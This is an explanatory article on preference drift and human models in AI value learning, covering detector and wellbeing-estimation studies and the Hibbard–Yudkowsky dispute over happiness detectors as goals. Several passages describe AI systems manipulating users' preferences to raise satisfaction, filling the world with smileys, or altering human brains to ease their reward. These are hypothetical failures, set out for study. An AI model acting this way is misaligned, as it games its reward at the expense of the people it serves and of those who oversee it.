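# Preference drift and changing models of humans in AI value learning

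## What does it mean for human preferences to drift?

Preference drift is change over time in what a person or a population wants, whatever its cause. It matters in AI value learning, the branch of AI research that studies how a machine can learn what people want and act on it. Such a system relies on a model of the people it serves. If their preferences change but the model doesn't, the system ends up pursuing things they no longer want. Updating the model as people change raises a different problem, because the system may have caused some of the change.

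Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example of preference drift in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems, so she tells her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and get her some fast food. They think it is unclear whether the assistant should follow her original instructions or respect what she wants now.

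To do either, the assistant needs a human model, the part of an AI system that represents who the people are, what they want and how well they are doing. Here the model would have to distinguish Alice from anyone else who uses her kitchen, represent her taste for fries and her worry about her health, and estimate whether she is getting better. What she wants can differ from what is good for her, so she may get exactly the dinner she wants and be worse off for it.

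Designers usually express what a person wants as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The system tries to make that number as large as possible. A salad might score 5 and a cheeseburger −3 in the week of Alice's resolution, with the scores reversed a month later. The system infers these numbers from what Alice does, says or chooses, which researchers call reward learning.

Reward learning has to rely on proxies, measurable signals such as a smile or a click that a system uses in place of what people really want. These proxies often carry little information. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built *PersonaMem-v3*, a test of how well AI systems understand their users, from more than a million anonymised records of social media activity. Only about 5% of the signals were explicit, such as likes and comments. In nearly 64% of the records, the user had skipped something.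 A skip may mean dislike or just that the person was busy, so Jiang and colleagues never draw a conclusion about anyone from a single skip. Alice's assistant has the same problem, because a week without takeaway orders could mean that she is keeping her resolution or that she walked to the restaurant.

Carroll and colleagues use a deliberately practical definition, in which a person's reward function at a given moment is whatever the best available reward learning method would output about them in their current state of mind. Alice's reward function has changed if the method gives different outputs about her at two different times, which it almost certainly will if the times are far enough apart (their extreme case is eighty years). This definition can include temporary changes. Alice does not want breakfast right after eating it, and a crude method would record that as a new preference.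 Carroll and colleagues would mostly rather not count such cases, but they concede that present methods mix up hunger, mood, mistaken beliefs and settled wants.

Some authors hold that people's underlying preferences never change and that any apparent change is superficial. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four arguments against this view. One is that self-restraint makes little sense unless people can expect their own motives to change and plan for it, as Alice did when she made her first request. This dispute matters less to the design of an assistant than one might expect. Even if Alice has one true reward function, Carroll and colleagues doubt that any method could recover it, so the function the system learns will keep changing, or at least seem to.

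### Why people change

It matters why Alice changed her mind, because a reasonable assistant would respond differently to different causes.

Perhaps something happened to her, such as a new job with late shifts. For *HorizonBench*, a test of whether AI assistants keep up with changes in their users' preferences, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) measured how often life events change people's everyday preferences. Over 13 weeks, 160 people repeatedly named a new experience they had planned for the coming fortnight and listed six preferences it might affect. They rated the six on a seven-point scale before the event and again two weeks later. Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences when between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this fairly demanding standard, 17.5% of 470 events changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%).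 The ratings that met the threshold moved by 3.64 points on average, although the threshold itself guarantees three of those points.

Some of those moves may not be drift. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the pairs twice in every session. Among the roughly 400 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to an identical pair changed around 6 to 20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. Some participants seem to have moved to a simpler rule that used fewer facts about the patients, while others just wavered. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but it is hard to tell these apart from a record of choices alone.

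Alice may also have found out what she liked all along. She expected to enjoy salads, ate them for a month, and didn't. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied this situation in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, using a game in which a person repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, like someone trying out a row of slot machines. A robot helper sees the choices but never the payoffs. The person's early choices are partly experiments, so a robot that assumes the person already knows what they like can misread them. Chan and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that people who play better alone do not necessarily do better with help. The robot can help more when a person's choices reveal more about the payoffs they have seen.

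Discovery is probably the easiest kind of drift to handle, because the person's underlying preferences stay the same. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the assistant can aim at the preferences that the person is on the way to discovering. It can do something similar when a person's beliefs change but their underlying goal doesn't. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody buys fluoride toothpaste because they think it prevents cavities. If they stop believing that, they may well switch toothpastes, but they still want good teeth.

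The move fails when the values themselves change. People sometimes change their values on purpose, for instance by practising an art to appreciate it better, and sometimes a new way of life changes them, which philosophers call a transformative change. Alice might decide on reflection that she would rather enjoy her food than live by rules about it, even if she knew all the facts both before and after. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that in such cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones.

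*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes how AI systems can alter what people want without arguing with them. A recommendation changes what people do, which then changes what they like. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar process in a second version of Alice's story. Her assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than pressing her to eat well. It soothes her, and she goes on eating badly. She is truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the first request might be horrified.

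The induced shift is the part of preference drift that the AI system causes. Measuring it would require comparing how Alice changed with the inaction baseline, which is how she would have changed if the system had done nothing. No one can observe that baseline. An induced shift is not always bad, since a therapy chatbot has to change at least some of its users to be useful.

When a system serves a whole population, the population's preferences can also change without any individual's changing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argues that early conditions shape people's core values and that a society's values therefore shift as new generations replace old ones. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 residents want a quiet high street. If ten of those 60 move away and ten people who want a lively one move in, the majority disappears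 even though everyone who stayed wants the same thing as before. A model of a population's preferences therefore has to specify who belongs to the population as well as what they want.

### Fixed and continually updated models

A designer can respond to drift in two basic ways. The system can use a fixed model of humans, which it learns once and keeps unchanged while it acts, or a continually updated model, which it relearns from people while it acts on them. The choice goes back to a dispute between Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether a detector of happy humans could serve as a machine's goal.

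A fixed model of a person goes out of date. If Alice's assistant uses one, it keeps refusing her burgers even after her doctor has given her the all-clear. An assistant that continually updates its model would stop refusing when she asks, but it learns from people it can influence. If its own soothing led Alice to ask, it is treating the result of its influence as evidence of what she wants.

A little arithmetic makes the connection between the two halves clearer. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, represent a user's values as a point V and the assistant's model of those values as a point M. At each step the model moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user, while the user, under the assistant's influence, moves a fraction α of the way towards the model:

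M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t))

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t))

Their full version adds random exploration, the pull of the user's neighbours and learning from the surroundings. Without those, if some outside event moves Alice from 0 to 1 while the model is still at 0, the gap between them is multiplied by 1 − α − λ at every step, and they converge at λ/(α + λ). With made-up values of λ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, they meet at 0.75, so the model has moved three quarters of the way to Alice and she has moved a quarter of the way back. If λ is 0, the model is fixed and Alice returns all the way to 0. This is a simple example of lock-in, in which a system keeps people at, or returns them to, the preferences it first learned.

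In both cases the model ends up matching Alice perfectly, so an engineer who checked only how well it predicts her would report success. This is one reason more data does not remove the dilemma. Further observation describes Alice more accurately as she is under the assistant's influence, but it does not reveal the inaction baseline. Retraining, which means fitting the model again on data collected after its previous version was deployed, has the same weakness. Carroll and colleagues point out that a person whom a system has locked in may simply tell it that they want to stay as they are.

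Even without any influence from the system, the record is ambiguous. Li and colleagues note that the same history of conversations can fit several different sequences of changes in the user, so they chose the changes first and generated the conversations from them. Asking Alice directly would help somewhat, but questions influence people too. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, although the odds are identical.

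Suppose the designer could overcome all of this, and knew what Alice would want in every state of mind and what would put her into each. Carroll and colleagues assume this knowledge in their formal model, in which reward functions can change in response to what the system does, and the problem remains. Early Alice and late Alice still disagree, and the designer must make a value judgment to choose between them, because no further fact about Alice would settle the choice. Carroll and colleagues don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People generally manage to help friends who change, in ways that both find acceptable, without a theory of how to do it.

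Standard methods mostly treat preferences as static. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a very common way of training chatbots on human ratings, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward function to their choices, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score highly. Tomašev and colleagues observe that the ratings are a snapshot that does not update once the chatbot is in use. Treating preferences as static is a simplification, but often a fair one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it for systems that deal with people briefly and apart from their wider social lives. They also point out that raters are mostly judging whether an answer is good of its kind, for example whether it follows the instructions, and such standards probably drift slowly. What Alice wants for dinner changes faster, which matters because her assistant may be ordering it for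 years.

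## How do systems recognise people and estimate their wellbeing?

Alice's story assumes that her assistant can tell there is a person in the kitchen and can judge, at least roughly, how she is doing. Systems usually do both with a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, or with a similar program that outputs a number, such as a happiness score from 1 to 10. Engineers collect examples that people have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels, so the engineers don't have to write down what a human looks like.

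### Learning to find a person

Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, trained a person detector on a small dataset. They work at Gritt Robotics, whose robots move among crews building solar farms and have to locate the workers. They started with YOLO11s, a network that had already learned general visual patterns from COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on 200 pictures with boxes around 536 people.

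A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. The network multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers, using millions of adjustable weights, and outputs boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Many of the boxes are wrong at first. A formula measures the mismatch between the network's boxes and the labelled ones as a single number, the loss, and the training procedure adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. This is repeated many times with more pictures. Nobody gives the network a definition of a human, so it learns to respond to whatever visual patterns accompanied the labelled boxes, such as upright outlines and pairs of legs.

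The confidence scores still need a cut-off. A low one finds more of the workers but also puts boxes around more wheelbarrows. Agarwal and colleagues set theirs using another 50 images, which contained 128 people. They picked the value that gave the highest F1, a score that combines recall (the share of real people that the detector finds) with precision (the share of its boxes that really contain a person):

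F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A box counts as a correct detection if the area it shares with the labelled box is at least half the area that the two cover together. At the best cut-off, 0.45, recall was 87.5% (112 of the 128 people). This figure is probably slightly too high, because the cut-off was chosen using the same 50 images.

Recall was much worse on unfamiliar pictures. Agarwal and colleagues rendered 200 simulated construction scenes and measured the detector's recall on 968 figures. It found 54.6% of the upright figures and about 17 percentage points fewer when the same figures knelt or bent. Replacing the original digital human model with new ones had also changed recall by about 17 points, so the detector was sensitive to differences that a person would hardly notice. Kneeling figures take up fewer pixels, but this explains only part of the gap between poses.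 Among 130 clearly separated figures, recall was 29 points lower for low poses than for standing ones, and 18 to 25 points lower when the figures had the same height in the image.

Training data may partly explain why detectors miss people in unusual postures. Ono (2025) reports in *HitoMi-Cam* that about 85% of the people in the COCO image dataset are upright. In Ono's simulated disaster rescue, with people in unusual postures, the best conventional detector reached an average precision (a summary of precision and recall across all cut-offs) of 53.8%. Ono's system scored 93.5% by ignoring body shape and detecting how clothing fibres reflect light. The system uses clothing as a proxy for people, so in principle it would detect a coat on a fence as a person and miss someone without clothes.

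Gathering more pictures may not help much if the software that prepares them discards the difficult ones. Agarwal and colleagues examined an automatic filter that keeps only people whose body joints it can locate with confidence. By four different checks, kneeling and bending workers passed the filter at about a quarter to two thirds of the rate for everyone else. None of the checks is fully reliable on the rejected pictures, but all four gave a lower rate for these workers.

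### Which people detectors miss

The share of pedestrians missed on real streets depends heavily on the detector, and about as much on its confidence cut-off. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. At a cut-off of 0.25, the best detector missed 5.6% of the pedestrians and the worst missed 41.9%. YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose model, missed 5.5% with no cut-off, 18.9% at 0.25 and 51.3% at 0.75, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without its cut-off.

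Detectors struggled most when a person's legs were hidden. The miss rate was about 21 points higher on average when an ankle, knee or hip was out of sight, but only about 5 points higher for an eye, ear or nose. It was also 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than from behind, which is a concern because a pedestrian side-on to a car is often crossing the road.

Pedestrian detectors also miss children more often than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight older detectors on 19,524 adults and 591 children. On average, they missed 23.8% of the adults and 43.9% of the children. Even Faster R-CNN, which missed only 5.2% of adults, missed 26.1% of children. Size is a likely reason, since children take up less of the image. By day, the detectors missed men and women at nearly the same average rate, but at night their miss rate was 3.4 percentage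 points higher for women.

The evidence on skin tone conflicts. Li, Chen and colleagues found an average gap of under half a point. In the related task of face detection, *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which detectors did worse on darker-skinned people. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, collected 10,318 photographs of 1,981 consenting people from 81 countries and areas. Person detectors did better on darker skin here, but better on lighter skin in *FACET* (2023), an older benchmark. Xiang and colleagues traced much of the difference to poses and to how much of the body was visible. For one detector, the skin-tone gap was no longer statistically significant among photographs that showed most of the body. Such gaps can still do harm. If a camera is placed where machinery usually blocks part of its view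 of one group of workers, the detector will miss more of them.

Detectors also mistake objects for people. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used a YOLO11 model to draw more than 276 million boxes on images from the web, then had someone check 200 of the images. The boxes were right in 82.5% of them. In 10% the model had boxed an object that wasn't human, and in 7.5% it had missed at least one person. The researchers had chosen a low cut-off to miss fewer people. They found no systematic differences in detection between demographic groups.

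When a system meant to serve people mistakes a mannequin for a person, it wastes some effort. But when it fails to detect a person, it leaves them out of its model of humans and gives no weight to their wellbeing, even if its designers had a good answer to the ethical question of who should count.

### Three meanings of wellbeing

Suppose the assistant has found Alice. How well she is doing could mean at least three things. Momentary pleasure is how good she feels right now, for instance while eating a burger. Life satisfaction is how she judges her life as a whole. Flourishing is whether her life is going well, which includes her health, her relationships and whether she has things worth doing, and she could be mistaken about it. A burger every evening might increase her momentary pleasure, leave her life satisfaction unchanged and slowly damage her flourishing.

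Researchers have mostly tested estimates of the first two. Hibbard (2001) made an early, broader proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines*, in which machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language, and to predict measures of quality of life such as health and wealth. Health and wealth are part of flourishing, or at least contribute to it, but a healthy and wealthy person can still be lonely.

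### Faces, voices and words

Most emotion recognition software learns to match the judgements of observers who look at a photograph or listen to a recording and decide what the person in it seems to feel. By this standard, it has improved quickly. In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), only four of 20 models that accept both images and text named the right emotion for more than 60% of faces. Most recognised happiness over 80% of the time, while nearly all failed at contempt. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that such models now exceed the agreement among experts on fine-grained facial emotions when the test uses more than the text of their answers.

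A system can agree with experts about a face without correctly identifying what the person feels. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on inferring emotion from facial movements in *Emotional expressions reconsidered*. They warned in the Association for Psychological Science's 2019 announcement that software might detect the movements but does not detect their psychological meaning. Barrett and other researchers later studied famous actors posing emotions. The actors used a variety of faces for the same emotion, and similar faces did not reliably correspond to the same emotion, according to Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements*.

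A better image model can't detect feelings that don't show on a person's face. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026), 20 people talked to a humanoid robot and then reported what they had felt. The robot's face-reading module detected emotions that differed significantly from those they reported. People tended to look serious and concentrated while talking to the robot, even when they were enjoying themselves. GPT-4, which read what they had said, was considerably more reliable. The sample is small, but the same problem could plausibly affect any assistant that watches people while they are busy with something.

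Voices have a similar problem. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on podcast segments that observers had rated for activation (from calm to excited) and valence (from negative to positive). They tested the models on other recordings, against both observers' ratings and the speakers' own. Their measure was the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC, which for predictions x and ratings y is

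CCC = 2 cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

It equals 1 for perfect agreement and is around 0 for none. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it penalises predictions that rise and fall with the ratings but are always too high or too spread out.

On a set of 273 natural monologues, the audio model scored 0.48 for activation against observers' ratings but only 0.03 against the speakers' own. Transcript-based models scored above 0.6 for valence against observers but only about 0.3 against speakers. The observers' ratings hardly matched the speakers' any better, with agreement of −0.04 for activation and 0.30 for valence. The models had been trained to predict how a stranger would hear the speaker, and they did this quite well.

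Estimates from text were much better for monologues that seemed important to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model score how personally significant each monologue was to its speaker. Agreement for the same model's estimates of valence reached 0.8 among the most significant monologues and was close to zero among the least significant. Perhaps people let their feelings show when the subject matters to them. But the same model scored significance and estimated valence, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its significance scores by hand, so it may partly have been selecting texts whose valence was easy for it to estimate.

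### Asking people directly

All these comparisons treat the person's own report as the truth. That is reasonable for momentary feelings, which nobody else is better placed to know, but it makes the accuracy of self-reports hard to test. Researchers can still check whether they are stable. El-Tawil and colleagues also used acted conversations whose speakers had rated their own emotions after watching the recordings. Observers agreed with these speakers much more, at 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. Acting probably explains part of this. El-Tawil and colleagues attribute it mainly to when the speakers gave their ratings, which is plausible because people who watch themselves on video become something like observers of themselves. If Alice's assistant asks how dinner was while she is eating, and asks again the next day, it may be measuring two different things.

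People also waver, as they did in the kidney-allocation experiments by Keswani and colleagues. Those experiments tested moral choices rather than feelings, but any such inconsistency limits how closely an estimate can match self-report. A score above that limit would only show that the system had learned to predict Alice's wavering.

Surveys usually measure life satisfaction by asking people to rate their life as a whole, for example from 1 to 10. The question is easy to ask and lets each person decide what matters to them. But the rating can't show whether someone is flourishing in a way they don't notice, and it is too coarse for an assistant to use to judge a single choice, such as what someone ate for dinner.

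### Clicks and watch time

Commercial systems seldom ask people about their wellbeing. A recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos a person sees, learns mostly from clicks, replies and watch time, because people produce these constantly and for free. Its developers can test it precisely by checking whether it correctly predicts what a user will click next. But this tests engagement, meaning how much people interact with the material, and people also interact with things that annoy them.

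*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for each participant with the latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants reported how the tweets made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like these. The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and participants said that these made them feel worse about that side. They also did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking picked for them, which engagement data alone would not have revealed.

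Ranking by people's stated preferences would have reduced the angry and hostile material, but it might also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. So stated satisfaction is probably a better guide than clicks to what users want from their feed, but it doesn't measure whether the feed is good for them, since someone can sincerely ask for more news and sleep worse because of it.

### Asking a language model how someone would feel

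A system can also predict a person's reactions from the situation, without observing them. *How Would the Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika et al., 2022) took this approach, using more than 60,000 videos with human annotations of the emotions viewers felt and of which videos were more pleasant to watch. Networks built to recognise actions in videos could learn to predict both, though with plenty of room for improvement. The models were judged on how viewers in general respond, so a model could do well and still be wrong about an individual such as Alice, who might be afraid of dogs.

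Language models can make such predictions without special training. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), four models estimated the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from short descriptions, with results that varied from place to place. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) repeated the exercise with six newer models and 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. Each model received a profile with details such as the person's age, job, household finances, religion and how much control they felt over their life, and had to answer the life satisfaction question as that person most likely would.

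Every model reproduced the tendency of richer people to be more satisfied, but exaggerated it. In the real answers, satisfaction was on average 0.217 points higher for each step up a ten-step income scale, and the models' slopes were 10% to 31% too steep. The models did much worse at reproducing the differences between people with similar incomes. Within income groups, the real answers had an average standard deviation of 2.17 points, compared with 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came closest, 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

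Some of this narrowing is unavoidable. If a profile explains a quarter of the variance in people's answers, the best possible predictions will have half the standard deviation of the real answers, because standard deviation is the square root of variance. Powdthavee found similar narrowing in ordinary statistical models trained on the survey itself. A model could also produce a wider spread by adding random errors, so a wider spread doesn't prove that its predictions are accurate.

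The narrowing still matters a great deal for an assistant, because the people who most need help are often at the bottom of the range. The six models broadly identified the income groups where very low satisfaction was common, but often misjudged how common it was. They also worked from facts that change slowly. In a follow-up experiment, Powdthavee changed only the income in 2,000 people's profiles, and Claude's estimate rose by about 0.15 points per income step, or roughly 1.4 points from the bottom of the income scale to the top. If Alice became miserable while her job, income and other recorded details stayed the same, a model working from such a profile would have no basis for changing its estimate.

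### Accuracy after the system starts to act

None of these studies measured how accuracy changes after a system has acted on its estimates for some time. The pedestrians didn't choose their clothes in response to the detector, and the survey respondents had answered before any of the six models made predictions about them. Dragut and colleagues came closest, because their robot tried to evoke particular emotions while estimating what people felt. But each participant had only two conversations of about five minutes, which is far too short to show whether the estimates would get worse with use.

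Estimates of wellbeing may well become less accurate once a system starts acting on them. Suppose Alice's assistant starts choosing her dinners by how much she smiles. If it searches hard enough, it may find meals that make her smile without making her any happier. She may also notice what it is doing and start smiling on purpose to get the meals she wants. Her smiles could therefore be an excellent guide to her mood in the first week and a poor one by the second month. To detect this change, someone would have to keep asking Alice how she felt and compare her answers with the assistant's estimates. The assistant could not be allowed to choose the questions or see her answers.

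## Can a fixed detector of happy humans serve as a goal?

An assistant that chooses Alice's dinners by her smiles follows, on a small scale, a design that Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed in 2001 for machines far more intelligent than people. Hibbard wanted an alternative to rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because laws are always ambiguous and he did not want a superintelligent machine searching them for loopholes. He thought it safer to shape the machine's goals.

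Under his plan, engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when people were unhappy. The complex machines would also learn to predict future happiness so that they could plan for it.

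The detector is a fixed model of humans that also serves as a reward function. One attraction is that engineers can test it while the machine is still too weak to do much harm. Hibbard wanted the machine to love people as a mother loves her children, and he warned against reducing its values to a single number such as average happiness, which might reward the deaths of unhappy people.

### Mannequins and smiley faces

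Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, attacked the idea on a mailing list in May 2003. He argued that vast numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a detector, and so would a drug that made people euphoric. The machine would seem to work until it had the physical power to replace people with mannequins.

Hibbard replied on 30 May 2003, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, that an intelligent mind would learn what human happiness involves, such as friends, freedom and enough to eat. He said that babies start out valuing warmth and milk and grow to love their mothers. He also said that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

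The comparison with babies is weaker than it looks. Hibbard himself notes in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004) that evolution gave human brains prior biases that help them learn. Those biases may be why a baby's liking for warmth and milk develops into love, and a machine would need something equivalent.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. This time he imagined a neural network that had learned to recognise smiling faces, and asked whether a superintelligence hard-wired to value what the network recognised would fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. The two men argued about the draft over ten days in June 2006, in public emails with the subject line *Re: Two draft papers*.

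On 5 June, Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a detector that recognised human expressions better than people do. He wrote that such a detector "will certainly not be fooled" by smileys. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

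Yudkowsky answered on 6 June that the AI is the code, not something that receives the code from the programmers, looks it over and hands it back if it seems wrong. He also thought correction would come too late. A young, weak system can't make molecular smileys, so its trainers never get to mark one as a mistake. By the time it can make them, the trainers' disapproval counts for very little against a galaxy full of smileys.

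### Telling things apart and classifying them

Yudkowsky clarified the exchange on 12 June by separating two abilities that Hibbard had conflated. A computer can tell two pictures apart by finding one pixel that differs, but to classify them it needs a rule about which differences matter, and the pictures don't contain that rule.

Suppose the training examples are three human smiles, labelled positive, and a dozen pictures of dogs, cats, cars and boats, labelled negative. The system later has to classify a smiley face. One rule labels it positive and another labels it negative, yet both fit every training example. A superintelligence would see that the smiley face is unusual, but this doesn't determine which label is correct.

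Yudkowsky quantified the problem in *Magical Categories*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. Each way of sorting all of them into smiles and non-smiles is a possible concept, so there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts. Each labelled image rules out half of the concepts that remain. In a toy world with only ten possible pictures, four labels would leave 2^6 = 64 concepts that fit, one for each way of sorting the other six pictures. The learner picks one through its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it favour some concepts over others that fit the examples equally well.

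Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a network on 100 photographs to spot camouflaged tanks, and it classified another 100 correctly. It then did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests, because all the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise the weather. He admits that the story may not be true. Tests of real systems that detect people provide better evidence. For example, Agarwal and colleagues found that one detector's recall changed when they swapped one digital human for another.

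Hibbard gave his best answer on 15 June. He argued that people constantly rely on shared classifications to understand each other, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify things as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them. Almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley is not a human, so the machine would learn this too.

This deals with the smiley quite well, since it adds information that the original labels lacked. (Engineers could also just add some smileys to the training set.) It works less well where people haven't considered a case or disagree about it. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage who depended on life support. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether switching off her life support would be murder, because nobody who labelled those pictures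 would have had to think about life support.

Yudkowsky's argument shows that success on the training examples doesn't guarantee success on cases unlike them, but it doesn't show that the machine would choose smileys. We can't tell which concept a particular learner will favour by counting the possible ones. A learner that picked at random among all the concepts that fit the examples would do no better than chance on a new picture. Real networks do much better, so their biases must overlap with ours to some extent. How far this overlap extends to unfamiliar cases is an empirical question, and neither man had data on it in 2006.

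Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could represent the difference between a smiley and a person, and Yudkowsky granted this. The scenario is still consistent, because in the 2001 design the detector gives out the reward and the rest of the machine plans how to get it. A planner that accurately represents smileys as pictures will still make them if the detector scores them highly. In an email of 7 June, Hibbard had asked whether Yudkowsky was predicting a failure of intelligence or of friendliness. The example is a failure of friendliness, because it combines a capable planner with a badly specified reward.

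A further problem would remain even if the detector counted exactly the expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. *Magical Categories* predicts that a superintelligence would then wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. A smile is only a proxy for happiness, and even a perfect smile detector could not distinguish happy people from people who are merely smiling.

### The turn to relearning

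By the time of the email exchange, Hibbard had moved away from the fixed detector. In the 2004 paper, he wrote that supervised learning could produce static abilities to recognise people and their happiness, but that it would be "safer to make these abilities dynamic" because the world changes, especially under the influence of machine intelligence. He proposed two sets of learning processes. The first set would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by agreement from the humans it currently recognised. The second would learn how to act, reinforced by happiness as the first set defined it.

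Hibbard was more explicit on 7 June 2006, when he repudiated his earlier statement that recognition should be hard-wired. He wasn't certain that a hard-wired system would fail, because people might become happier by evolving into other physical forms, and a superintelligence might understand this and modify itself to keep recognising them. But he reasoned that anyone hoping for this might as well build in continued learning from the start.

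The same day, another member of the list, Robin Lee Powell, objected that a machine rewarded for happiness would switch on people's pleasure centres and leave them on. Hibbard replied on 8 June that most people would not recognise this as long-term life satisfaction, which they associate with love, meaningful work and curious conversation, and neither would the machine. He added that these expressions of happiness may change as humans evolve, so he now thought the machine should continuously relearn them from people.

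Powell had also said that he wouldn't do such a thing because he cared about what people said they wanted, whereas Hibbard's machine would act only on what made them happy. Hibbard answered that what people say is part of how they express their emotions. That is true, but it treats a refusal as more evidence about someone's mood, which a machine could outweigh with other evidence. If Alice says she doesn't want to be soothed, she is doing more than reporting how she feels.

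Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the old proposal and the new one. On 12 June, he replaced the smileys with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!", which a machine might count as human agreement with its definition of happiness. His dismissal of the new proposal seems too quick. Even a perfect detector is bound to go wrong if it stays fixed and people change enough, and relearning addresses that. But the new design must still decide what counts as a human and as agreement, so the classification problem remains, at an earlier step. Anyone the detector misses at the outset also has no say in correcting it.

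In his email of 15 June, Hibbard said that the revision was more likely to produce a friendly machine. He thought this was about the best anyone could do, because he did not believe anyone could prove that a machine would stay friendly forever. He also said that he would intervene if someone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper, though he saw no chance of that.

### Making people easier to please

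Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard wrote that his idea contained a different error. The AI, he said, would maximise its reinforcement by modifying humans so that it could more easily give them long-term life satisfaction. He credited the general point to Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, who had described how a system that learns from rewards may take control of whatever produces them. In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard wrote that the 2001 proposal may cause AI systems to alter people so that they express more happiness. An illustration shows a machine that first earns its reward by helping a man with his work, and then operates on his brain so that the reward no longer depends on helping.

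This failure can occur even if the detector is accurate, because the people are real and may be sincerely satisfied. The system induces the shift in them, and its own objective rewards it for doing so. Powell came close to describing this failure in 2006 with the example of pleasure centres, as did Yudkowsky with the example of permanent smiles.

Relearning does not prevent it. Hibbard's 2012 note also covers the 2004 paper, in which recognition was already dynamic. A continually updated detector would keep track of what satisfaction looks like in the altered people and go on rewarding the machine for producing it. (Hibbard's later equations try to avoid this by judging future outcomes by the values people held before the machine acted.)

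Hibbard also called the smiley argument "moot" because he had now admitted the true error. That error alone is enough to reject his 2001 design, but a designer who prevented the machine from altering anyone would still have to worry about what the detector counts as a person.

### What happens to the true score

Since then, researchers have measured what happens when a system optimises hard against a learned reward. Most of the evidence comes from chatbots trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward function, called a reward model, to people's choices. Because the reward model is a proxy, its scores can rise while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

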